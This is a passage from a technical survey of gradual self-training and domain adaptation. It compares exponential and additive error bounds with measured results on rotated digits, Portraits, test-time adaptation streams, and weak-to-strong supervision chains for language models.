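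$$\varepsilon_T(h_T) \;\le\; \varepsilon_T(\bar h) + \frac{3+3M\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}}{T} + 3T\lambda\Delta_{\max} + (\text{terms that vanish as } n \text{ grows}).$$

The loss of $\bar h$ appears once in the bound, with a coefficient of 1, which is what Dong and colleagues mean by linear dependence on the average learning error. The exponential bound instead multiplies the source loss by $\beta^T$.

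The bound's constants are large. With $M = 1$ and 95% confidence, the second term is $17.7/T$, so the bound is vacuous for chains of fewer than 18 steps even with unlimited data. This happens because the argument treats each domain as one observation. Wang and colleagues avoid this by counting individual examples.

In the exponential bound, each step satisfies $e_t \le 2q + \alpha^* + c_n$, and earlier steps affect this bound only through $q$, the share of wrong labels. True labels make $q$ zero, so the bound stays at $\alpha^* + c_n$ for any $T$. If the target alone lacks labels, Lemma 1 adds only the last shift, multiplied by the larger of $R$ and 1.

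The earlier calculation, with half-margin steps, $\alpha^* = 0.1\%$ and unlimited data, gave a bound of 34.1% after four steps with pseudo-labels. With true labels, the bound is 0.1%. With 2,000 examples per domain and $BR = 1$, the bound with pseudo-labels was about 16% after one step and 80% after two, but with true labels it is about 15% at every step. All the growth with $T$ in this bound therefore comes from the missing labels. Dong and colleagues say it is unclear whether exponential growth is unavoidable without labels.

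The measured loss of accuracy from missing labels is much smaller. With true labels in the intermediate domains, Shi and Liu's ordinary training reached 98.4% on rotated digits, compared with 90.1% with pseudo-labels. Adversarial self-training reached 97.2%, recovering most of the difference. On Portraits, Dong and colleagues reached 87.8% with five labelled domains and 91.5% with twelve, while the pseudo-labelling results above are between 82% and 86%. Dong and colleagues' method also learns a representation that brings neighbouring domains closer together, so labels may not explain the whole gap.

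Even with labels, gradual training can do worse than direct adaptation. On satellite images, Dong and colleagues' gradual method with a convolutional network reached 36.9%, compared with 41.9% for direct adaptation. Giving the model a memory of earlier domains raised the result to 43.5%. They suspect that the first version did worse because it was trained on only part of the data at a time.

### A few true labels

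Labelling every example would make self-training unnecessary, but labelling a small sample at each step may be practical. Suppose people label a random share $\phi$ of the examples and the learner trains on these labels and on pseudo-labels for the rest. The share of wrong labels falls from $q$ to $(1-\phi)q$, so the growth factor becomes $(1-\phi)\beta$. For $\beta = 4$, people would have to label more than three quarters of the data to stop the bound from growing exponentially.

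A few human labels can help much more if the learner gives them priority. In the original worst-case chain, the mislabelled group starts at 1% of the data. If the learner must classify the human-labelled examples correctly, a single one from this group forces the boundary past it and corrects the whole group. A random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including such an example at the first step, and a 92% chance once the group has grown to 2.5%. But one mistaken human label could move the boundary just as far.

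Choosing which examples to label, known as active learning, should also save effort. Sagawa and Hino cite two 2022 methods, both by Zhou and colleagues, that combine active learning with gradual or continual adaptation.

*Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studies object detection after a single change of domain and describes several ways to improve the filter with a few target labels. One raises the confidence threshold for classes that appear too often in the pseudo-labels. Another compares the old model's predictions with the true labels and sets each class's threshold to keep as many correct predictions as possible. The title calls the outcome a bitter lesson, which suggests that training directly on the few labels is at least competitive with these methods.

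## Error measured along real and simulated chains

The growth factor $\beta$ in the exponential bound is at least 2, which would turn a source error of 2% into more than 100% within six steps. Measured errors grow far more slowly. Kumar and colleagues tested chains of seven or more steps, and for most of these they report enough about the start and end to calculate the average growth.

### Three chains

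The first chain is synthetic. It has two classes, each normally distributed in 100 dimensions. Each class starts with one random centre and covariance and gradually shifts to another. The learner is a logistic regression trained on 500 labelled source examples and 500 unlabelled examples from each of ten later domains. Theorem 4.1 requires round classes, which these are not, but they hardly overlap. At the start their centres are about 14 apart, and the standard deviation is at most 0.32 in any direction.

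The second chain uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The source has 5,000 labelled images rotated by up to 5 degrees. The rotation then rises evenly to 60 degrees over 42,000 unlabelled images, and the target has 2,000 images rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Dividing the 42,000 images into blocks of 2,000 gives 21 steps of about 2.6 degrees each. Each image appears at only one angle, so the network can't learn from the same image at successive angles.

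Portraits is the third chain, with seven steps. The table gives the accuracy on the target, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Gaussian | Rotating digits | Portraits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unadapted source model | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data, pooled | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

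The source model does no better than guessing on the Gaussian data, because the direction that separates the classes at the start is almost perpendicular to the one that separates them at the end. Pooling the unlabelled data recovers most of the accuracy on the Gaussian data but very little on the digits. The pooled and gradual learners train on the same intermediate images, so the 50-point difference between them on the digits comes from training on those images in order.

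The advantage on Portraits, the only real dataset of the three, is less secure. Direct self-training had only 2,000 target photographs to learn from, because nobody can generate more. When Kumar and colleagues trained every method for 50% more epochs (passes through the data), direct self-training rose to 80.7% and gradual self-training stayed at 83.9%, narrowing the gap from 7 points to about 3.

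### Average growth per step

If the error grew by the same factor at each of $T$ steps, that factor would be $(\text{end error}/\text{start error})^{1/T}$. The networks had an error of 2% to 3% on new source images, including 2% on Portraits.

| Chain | Steps | End error | Growth per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotating digits | 21 | 12.1% | 1.07–1.09 |
| Rotating digits, no confidence filter | 21 | 19.7% | 1.09–1.12 |
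| Rotating digits, blocks of 1,000 | 42 | 9.6% | 1.03–1.04 |
| Portraits | 7 | 16.2% | 1.35 |
| Portraits, no confidence filter | 7 | 18.3% | 1.37 |
| Portraits, blocks of 1,000 | 14 | 16.2% | 1.16 |
| Portraits, later target | 10 | 39.4% | 1.35 |

(The step counts follow the pseudocode in the appendix. The main text describes one more round on the target itself, which would lower the first figure for Portraits from 1.35 to 1.30. For the later target, the count assumes blocks of 2,000.)

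An error that doubled at every step would go from 2% to 16% in three steps. On Portraits, that increase took seven steps, and on the digits the error was still at 12% after 21 steps. The unfiltered runs are a fairer comparison because the theorem assumes that no examples are removed, but their error grows hardly any faster. These results don't contradict the theorem, which covers the worst case. The theorem also concerns ramp loss with two classes, whereas these results are error rates, and the digits have ten classes.

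The Gaussian chain is missing from the table because Kumar and colleagues report no start error for it. With classes this far apart, the start error could be practically zero, which would make a growth factor meaningless.

The errors at the start and end of a chain are not enough to show whether error multiplies or adds at each step. Halving the block size gives more evidence, because it doubles the number of steps and leaves the total shift unchanged. With the smaller blocks, the error stayed at 16.2% on Portraits and fell from 12.1% to 9.6% on the digits, although the confidence intervals for the digits overlap. So in this range the error seems to depend on how far the data move and hardly at all on the number of steps. That fits the shift term $T\Delta$ of the additive bound but not the sampling term $T/\sqrt{n}$, which becomes 2.8 times as large when $T$ doubles and $n$ halves.

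I think most of the extra error on the later Portraits target comes from photographs that are much harder for a model trained on the early ones, rather than from compounding. Kumar and colleagues extended the intermediate photographs from 14,000 to 20,000 and tested on the next 2,000, all taken after 1973. Accuracy dropped to 60.6%. The three extra steps added 23 points of error, where the first seven had added 14, and the growth factor is 1.35 for both chains, which is consistent with exponential growth. But self-training directly on the target, which passes through no chain of domains, also got worse by about 20 points, from 76.9% to 56.5%.

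Another experiment uses the same digits in every domain and rotates them by 3 degrees at each of 20 steps. With 2,000 images, gradual self-training reached 93.1% accuracy, compared with 28.3% for the source model. The network learns the true labels of these same images before the rotation begins, so its starting error may be well below 2%. Even if it mislabelled only one image in 2,000 at the start, its error would have grown by a factor of just 1.28 per step.

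Accuracy in this experiment fell from 91.7% with 5,000 images to 87.4% with 20,000, although every bound improves as $n$ grows. The bounds assume a fresh sample at every step, which this design doesn't provide. A network trained repeatedly on the same images may partly memorize their labels, which is easier with 2,000 images than with 20,000.

### Mixing in rotated images

When another 5% of the digits jumped to the final angle at each of 20 steps, gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy on the target. Direct self-training reached 33.0%, a difference within the margin of error. When the digits rotated gradually instead, gradual self-training reached 87.9%.

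Mixing fails because the next classifier can learn what a strongly rotated digit looks like only from the source model's pseudo-labels for those images, and about 68% of those labels are wrong. At the first step only 5% of the images are strongly rotated, so these errors make up only about 3.4% of all the pseudo-labels. But no intermediate angle supplies better labels, and by the last step every image is rotated.

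The additive theory has trouble accounting for this case when $p = 1$. In Wasserstein-1 distance, the mixing steps add up to exactly the direct distance from source to target, which is the smallest total any chain can have. With equal $T$ and $n$, the additive bound is therefore at least as good for the mixing chain as for the rotating one, and advice to minimise $T\Delta$ gives no reason to avoid the mixing chain. The problem does appear with a larger $p$. In Wasserstein-2 distance, a mixing step can be $\sqrt{1/20} \approx 0.22$ of the direct distance, which makes the path up to 4.5 times as long as necessary.

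The experiment favours $W_\infty$, under which every mixing step is large. It doesn't confirm the exact condition $s < 1/R$, because nobody measured $s$ or $R$ for the rotating digits, where the method succeeded.

### Error against the number of steps

Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps systematically. They fixed the source and target, chose three values of $n$ for each dataset, and ran gradual self-training 20 times for each combination of $n$ and $T$. The four datasets cover quite different shifts:

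- rotated digits, from 0 to 60 degrees,
- digits whose pixel values rise gradually from the range 0–1 to the range 1–2,
- Portraits, with a source from 1905 to 1930 and a target from 2010 to 2013,
- CoverType, a table of 54 features for predicting the type of forest, sorted by distance to water.

For every $n$ they consider, Wang and colleagues find that the target error first falls and then rises as the number of steps $T$ increases. They take this as confirmation that a best number of steps exists.

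The rise in error shows that extra rounds of pseudo-labelling eventually add more error than they remove. The fall is harder to interpret because $n$ is fixed for each domain, so a longer chain also uses more unlabelled data, which may explain some of the improvement. In Kumar's runs with smaller blocks, the total amount of data stayed the same, and doubling the number of steps made little difference.

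The shape also does not distinguish between the two bounds, because the exponential bound can fall and then rise as steps are added. With very few steps, $s$ is close to the margin, so $\beta$ is large. If the source and target are 2.9 margins apart, for example, $\beta^T$ is 216,000 for three steps, about 2,450 for five and about 3,360 for six.

### Newer results on these benchmarks

Huang and colleagues compare their flow-based method, FlowGDA, with earlier ones on the same four kinds of data. FlowGDA reaches 97.0% accuracy on rotated digits, 99.2% on colour-shifted digits, 87.6% on Portraits and 76.1% on CoverType. They list gradual self-training at 83.8%, 74.0%, 82.6% and 73.5%.

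The comparison slightly favours the new method by understating earlier results. The figures of 83.8% and 82.6% match an experiment in which Kumar and colleagues deliberately started from a source model trained without regularisation. Their main results are 87.9% and 83.8%. Shi and Liu's adversarial self-training is listed at 90.6% on the digits, but its best setting reached 97.2%.

FlowGDA also provides little evidence about how pseudo-label errors accumulate, because it doesn't train on pseudo-labels. It learns how representations move from one domain to the next, and at every stage it checks the transported source examples against their true labels. Removing that check lowers accuracy by 2.3 points on average, and by 2.8 on Portraits and CoverType.

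One of their tests bears on the choice of chain. With the digits at 0 degrees in the source and 60 in the target, they varied the angle of a single intermediate domain. Accuracy was highest and most stable near 30 degrees, and lowest without any intermediate domain. The exponential bound would also favour two equal steps, since it grows with the size of the longest step.

### Models that adapt to long streams

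Much longer chains exist in test-time adaptation, a neighbouring field where a deployed model updates itself on unlabelled inputs as they arrive. The model can go through 100,000 updates because it makes one small adjustment per batch, often of 64 images, instead of retraining on thousands as in gradual self-training. Many methods adjust only a few parameters in the normalisation layers, and many raise the model's confidence in its own predictions instead of fitting hard pseudo-labels. The inputs move from one kind of image corruption to another, such as fog or blur, instead of getting steadily further from the source.

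Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built streams of 7.5 million images for this purpose. They apply two corruptions to each image and gradually exchange one for the other, while keeping the images about equally hard for the unadapted source model. They compare these streams with an older one of 750,000 images, which simply joins 15 corruptions. The table shows the average accuracy of some of the methods on the long streams of medium difficulty.

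| Method | 750,000 images | 7.5 million images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unadapted source model | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

Tent only increases confidence. CoTTA learns from a slowly changing average of its own past weights. ETA increases confidence but ignores uncertain and repetitive predictions, and EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the source weights. Press and colleagues propose RDumb as a deliberately simple baseline; it is ETA with a full reset to the source model every 1,000 updates. Among the published methods they tested that train weights, only EATA stayed above the source model on the long streams. When the network was a vision transformer instead, EATA also fell below the source model (38.5% against 42.0%). A simpler method, which trains no weights and only recalculates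 the normalisation statistics for each batch, also stayed above the source model, with 27.9% on the medium-difficulty streams.

Only graphs show when each method falls below the source model, but the averages limit how late this can happen. The source model's accuracy stays near 17.3% throughout. Tent's average accuracy is only 1.4%, so it must have fallen below that level within the first 8% of the stream, or about 9,500 updates. The same calculation gives upper limits of about 7,500 updates for ETA and 52,000 for CoTTA. On the shorter stream, however, ETA showed no sign of failing in 11,700 updates, so the number of updates alone doesn't determine when a model fails.

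Press and colleagues reproduce the failure with two Gaussian classes in the plane. They shift the data once, by a small rotation and added noise, and then train a simple classifier to become more confident over 60,000 updates. With moderate noise, accuracy improves and stays high. With much stronger noise roughly perpendicular to the direction that separates the classes, accuracy improves at first and then collapses, even though the data do not shift again. It collapses because the classifier turns towards the noisy direction, where it can be more confident. Self-training fails in the same way on the elongated Gaussian classes discussed earlier.

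### Resets and frozen teachers

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested whether averaging prevents such failures. In the methods they study, a "student" learns from the outputs of a "teacher", whose weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher typically keeps 99.9% of its old weights at each update, so the source model's direct share of the teacher falls to 37% after 1,000 updates and about 0.005% after 10,000.

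One study repeated standard test sequences 20 times. In a stripped-down version with only a consistency loss, accuracy on corrupted images was 27.3% for a single pass and averaged 7.9% over 20 passes, compared with 18.0% for the source model. Accuracy began to decline after the second pass, or after the third with a contrastive loss, which trains the network to recognise two altered versions of the same image. Across four complete methods, five long benchmarks and two batch sizes, accuracy ended at least one percentage point below the source model in 21 of 40 cases, 13 with batches of 10 images and eight with batches of 64. Small batches mean more updates for the same data, but they also make the normalisation statistics less reliable.

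Freezing the teacher at the source weights reduced the 21 cases to three. Sójka and colleagues also measured the share of images that the source model classifies correctly and the adapted model gets wrong. This share kept rising in most experiments with an averaged teacher but stayed level with a frozen one. The difference is good evidence that the failures come from errors passing from teacher to student and back.

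Some models did well without this protection. With batches of 64, CoTTA averaged 52.8% accuracy over 20 passes through the corrupted ImageNet images, and freezing its teacher lowered that to 35.4%. The two studies' results also differ for Tent on CIFAR10-C, a set of small corrupted images. Press and colleagues saw no collapse after 100 million images, while Sójka and colleagues measured 20.1% accuracy over 20 passes, far below the source model's 56.5%. Different settings could explain this, since a tenfold higher learning rate lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 56.0% to 10.3% on the same images.

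Resets and frozen teachers work because the source model stays accurate enough to be useful throughout these streams. In gradual self-training, the source model is usually too inaccurate on the later domains. On digits rotated by 60 degrees, only 32% of a frozen teacher's labels would be correct, and direct self-training, which starts from the same labels, reached 33.0% accuracy.

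## How many steps the bounds allow

On rotating digits, gradual self-training still gave a useful classifier after 21 steps. The bounds guarantee one only for much shorter chains. Setting each bound equal to the largest acceptable final loss, $\tau$, and solving for $T$ gives the number of steps that bound allows.

### Steps under the exponential bound

The simplified bound requires $\beta^{T+1}(e_0 + c_n) \le \tau$, where $c_n$ is the sampling term for one step. Taking logarithms gives

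$$T \;\le\; \frac{\log\big(\tau/(e_0+c_n)\big)}{\log\beta} - 1.$$

($c_n$ also depends on $T$, but only through a logarithm, so a rough guess for $T$ is good enough there.) With unlimited data and a generous tolerance of $\tau = 50\%$, the formula allows these numbers of steps:

| Source loss $e_0$ | $\beta$ close to 2 | $\beta = 4$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 3 |
| 0.01% | 11 | 5 |
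| 0.0001% | 17 | 8 |

Cutting the source model's loss to a tenth adds $\log 10/\log\beta$ steps, which is 3.3 when $\beta$ is close to 2 and 1.7 when it is 4. Tightening the tolerance from 50% to 10% removes $\log 5/\log\beta$ steps, which is 2.3 and 1.2 for the same values of $\beta$. If $\alpha^* = 0$, the unsimplified series allows one more step in every cell of the table. The bounds allow at most three steps for the source networks of Kumar and colleagues, which have errors of 2% to 3%.

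Counting steps is a little misleading, because a chain of tiny steps may not get anywhere. A more useful question is how far the data can move. Suppose $T$ equal steps cover a distance of $D$ margins, so that $sR = D/T$. With unlimited data and $\alpha^* = 0$, the series keeps the loss below $\tau$ as long as

$$D \;\le\; T\left(1 - 2\,(e_0/\tau)^{1/T}\right).$$

For $\tau = 50\%$ and a source loss of 1%, the bound allows the data to move at most 1.4 margins, in two steps. A source loss of 0.1% allows 2.3 margins in four steps, and 0.01% allows 3.2 margins in five. The best step length is about 0.63 margins whatever the distance. At that length, the bound grows about 15-fold for every margin the data move, so cutting the source loss to a tenth extends the range by only 0.86 margins.

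These limits disappear when $e_0$, $\alpha^*$ and the sampling term are all zero, and under some of the stronger data conditions discussed earlier.

### A limit on total shift

The additive bound has no fixed limit on the number of steps. With unlimited data, it requires only

$$T\Delta \;\le\; \frac{\tau - e_0}{\lambda\sqrt{R^2+1}}.$$

Even with $\tau = 100\%$ and $\lambda = 1$, the total shift has to stay below $1/\sqrt{R^2+1}$, which is less than one margin (0.71 margins for $R = 1$ and 0.995 for $R = 10$). A tolerance of 50% halves this limit. One step of 0.3 counts the same toward the limit as 3,000 steps of 0.0001.

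This result needs the assumption that retraining reproduces the old classifier's outputs. For hard labels, the bound derived earlier from the average shift applies instead, and it grows with $T$ even when the total shift is fixed. The next table compares all three, with $R = \lambda = 1$, $e_0 = 1\%$, $\tau = 50\%$ and unlimited data. The last two columns use $\max(R, 1)$ in place of the larger constant $\sqrt{R^2+1}$.

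| Shift at each step | Exponential | Additive | Hard labels, average shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every example moves half a margin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every example moves a tenth of a margin | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Every example moves a hundredth of a margin | 4 | 49 | 6 |
| 1% of examples move half a margin | 1 | 98 | 8 |
| No example moves | 4 | no limit | 49 |

The exponential column hardly changes once the steps are short, because $\beta$ cannot fall below 2. The additive column is 0.49 divided by the average shift. In the third row, the additive bound's 49 steps cover only about half a margin in total, while the exponential bound allows a total of 1.4 margins if the steps are longer. So for data that move as a whole, the additive bound allows many more steps but a shorter total distance.

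### The cost in data

With finite data, the additive bound also grows by $c_n$ at every step. Consider an example with $R = \lambda = B = 1$, a source loss of 1%, a total shift of 0.1, 95% confidence and a tolerance of 50%. The bound allows two steps with 2,000 examples per domain and 22 with 200,000, so a hundred times more data allows roughly ten times as many steps. Under the exponential bound, the same increase in data adds at most 3.3 steps when $\beta$ is close to 2, and 1.7 when it is 4.

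In the exponential bound, the product $BR$ determines most of the sampling term. $B$ limits the typical length of an input and $1/R$ is the margin, so $BR = 10$ means inputs are about ten times as long as the margin. That isn't extreme, since a digit image with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 can have length up to 28. In the other two bounds, $B$ already includes $R$, so the corresponding value is $B = 10$.

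The table gives the number of unlabelled examples needed per step to keep the sampling part of each bound below 10 percentage points, with these values, $\beta = 4$ and 95% confidence.

| Steps | Exponential, simplified | Exponential, series | Additive | Hard labels, average shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47 million | 180,000 | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| 2 | 760 million | 4.6 million | 740,000 | 1.7 million |
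| 5 | 3.1 trillion | 22 billion | 4.7 million | 42 million |
| 10 | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{16}$ | 19 million | 570 million |

The simplification multiplies the data requirement at five steps by 144. Under the series, each extra step still requires about 16 times more data per domain. Making each domain 2.5 times as large as the next, the best ratio for $\beta = 4$, only halves the total. With $\beta$ close to 2, each of the five steps would need 180 million examples.

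All of these figures are far larger than those in the experiments. The rotating-digit chain had 42,000 unlabelled images in total, and none of the bounds comes close to guaranteeing the results observed on it.

If the total number of unlabelled examples $N$ is fixed, each of the $T$ steps gets $n = N/T$ examples, and the sampling part of the additive bound grows like $T^{3/2}/\sqrt{N}$. This part is therefore smallest when the data are divided into as few domains as possible.

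### The formula for the best number of steps

Wang and colleagues reach a different conclusion, that their bound has a best $T$ and that this could explain why moderately long chains work well. They start from a limit $\Delta_{\max}$ on the average shift and minimise

$$f(T) = T\Delta_{\max} + \frac{T}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}.$$

The first two terms grow with $T$ and the last one shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives

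$$T^* = \left(\frac{1}{2(1+\Delta_{\max}\sqrt n)}\right)^{2/3}.$$

The algebra is correct, but the result is always less than one step. Its maximum is 0.63, at $\Delta_{\max} = 0$, and it is 0.2 for $n = 2{,}000$ and $\Delta_{\max} = 0.1$. Over whole numbers of steps, $f$ therefore increases with each additional step.

Wang and colleagues note that such a short chain may not reach the target. If $L$ is the distance from source to target, the chain needs at least $L/\Delta_{\max}$ steps, so they take the larger of this number and $T^*$. When the target is at least one full step away, $L/\Delta_{\max}$ is at least 1 and is the larger of the two, so the formula gives the fewest steps that the limit on step size permits.

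Shrinking the steps as $T$ grows, so that the total shift stays at $L$, does not help. The first term of $f$ is then constant, and the sum of the other two is again smallest at $T = 0.63$. For $L = 0.5$ and $n = 2{,}000$, $f$ is 0.545 with one step, 0.622 with five and 0.731 with ten. Following the bound literally would mean skipping the intermediate domains and adapting directly to the target.

The paper states the best $T$ only up to logarithmic factors, and these can be large. For a three-layer network, the full bound has $\sqrt{(\log nT)^7/(nT)}$ in place of the last term of $f$. With $n = 2{,}000$ and every hidden constant set to 1, the minimum moves to about 130 steps when the domains don't shift, and to about 27 when $\Delta_{\max} = 0.1$. But the bound is above 1,600% at both minima. The bound also holds without this last term, and removing the term eliminates both minima.

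So this formula does not explain why measured error first falls and then rises as $T$ grows. The error more likely falls because the source and target stay fixed in those experiments, so a longer chain has smaller shifts. The additive bound depends only on the total shift, so dividing it into smaller steps does not lower the bound. Dividing the shift can lower the exponential bound, which has a true optimum at a step length of 0.63 margins. Its values are much too pessimistic, but it has the right kind of dependence on step size.

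An experiment by He and colleagues helps distinguish this explanation from the earlier one, that longer chains used more unlabelled data. They generate extra domains by interpolating between the features of examples in neighbouring domains, which adds steps without new images. The source has upright digits and the target has the same digits rotated by 45 degrees, with four real domains in between.

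| Generated domains in each gap | Total steps | Target accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 75.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 83.8% |
| 2 | 15 | 84.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 86.4% |
| 4 | 25 | 82.7% |

Most of the gain comes from the first extra domain in each gap. The drop at the end is about as large as the uncertainty (each figure has a margin of about 2 points), so it is only weak evidence that there is a best number of extra domains. More steps also mean more training, which may account for part of the gain.

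With no real intermediate domains, generated ones did not help. Accuracy was 50.3% without them and between 47% and 49% with one to four. He and colleagues suggest that a straight path between upright and rotated digits imitates rotation poorly. Short steps help only if the intermediate data resemble stages of the real change.

He and colleagues acknowledge that it is "still unclear what exact number should be chosen" in practice. They suggest trying several values of $T$ and comparing the results on target examples with highly confident pseudo-labels. This is risky if each model is tested against its own pseudo-labels. In the example with two points per domain, direct self-training labels every target point wrong with full-margin scores, so it would score perfectly on such a test. A few true target labels would be a much safer guide. He and colleagues find that tuning is usually unnecessary,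 since their method works about equally well across the values they tried.

### When each model trains a stronger one

Some proposals for supervising very capable AI systems use a similar chain. A weak model labels data for a slightly stronger one, which then labels data for an even stronger one, perhaps on harder tasks each time. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea, which they call bootstrapping, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained small language models on true labels and fine-tuned larger ones on the small models' predictions, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

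Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's performance} - \text{teacher's performance}}{\text{student's ceiling} - \text{teacher's performance}},$$

where the ceiling is what the student achieves when it trains on true labels. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it directly. On chess puzzles, passing the labels through models of intermediate size was the best of the methods they tried. OpenAI's *weak to strong generalization*, a summary of the research, is more cautious and calls the results of bootstrapping "signs of life".

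Part of the exponential theory carries over. The argument that counts wrong pseudo-labels twice needs only a loss between 0 and 1 and a student that fits the labels as well as any model of its kind. It doesn't require teacher and student to come from the same family of models. For hard labels and the ramp loss, each step therefore satisfies

$$e_t \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-sR_{t-1}}\,e_{t-1} + \alpha^*_t + c_{n,t},$$

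where $R_{t-1}$ belongs to the teacher, and $\alpha^*_t$ and the sampling term $c_{n,t}$ belong to the student. A stronger student can have a smaller $\alpha^*_t$, but a more flexible family also needs more data.

If all the models label the same kind of data, $s = 0$ and the growth factor is 2. The linear bound for chains without shift, $(T+1)e_0$, also still holds if each student can represent its teacher exactly, because the proof only needs the old classifier to be among the candidates. With unlimited data, a source loss of 1% and a tolerance of 50%, the linear bound allows 49 generations instead of four. But supervisors in this setting usually have a much higher loss, and at 20% the bound allows only one generation.

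The main finding of Burns and colleagues is that a student can be better than its teacher, and neither bound can show this. The additive bound is even less suitable, because its proof assumes that the student copies the teacher's output on every training example. A student that also did this on new examples would have a PGR of 0.

Harder tasks introduce a shift for which the margin assumption is difficult to justify. The assumption requires every example to move less than the teacher's margin, but hard tasks are the ones on which the teacher is unsure or wrong. There is also no obvious way to measure the distance between an easy chess puzzle and a hard one, so $s$ has no clear value. The requirement that every domain have a good classifier is easier to meet than in ordinary gradual self-training, because only the student at that step has to be capable of the task.

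More recent theory mostly studies one teacher and one student, and it gives mixed support for longer chains:

- *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a student that trains by gradient descent on the signs of a weak model's scores. These are the same hard labels as in Kumar's theorem, but the inputs come from a single distribution that never shifts.
- *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the student's error in classification. The teacher has to be accurate and well calibrated, and the student should not train for too long, or it will fit the teacher's mistakes. For regression, the student can beat the teacher by at least the amount they disagree, under certain assumptions.
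- *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its framework, training on weak labels does not give a consistent estimator, so the student may not approach the correct answers even with unlimited data.

The regression result is the most encouraging for chains, because if every step brought an improvement, error would shrink along the chain instead of accumulating. However, each new pair of models would have to meet the assumptions again, and a student that beats its teacher may still not be accurate or calibrated enough to teach the next one. The bounds also don't account for the practical difficulties of running a chain. *Trust Functions* (2026) counts iterative weak-to-strong chains among the methods that often need several teachers, repeated queries or complicated pipelines.

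The biggest difference from gradual self-training is that the student, a large language model, already knows a great deal before it sees any weak labels. Burns and colleagues hope the labels need only draw this knowledge out. They warn that their experiments may make this look too easy, because the pretraining data contained examples of people doing the same tasks well. Models that surpass people may have learned their skills in other ways, which could make those skills harder to draw out.
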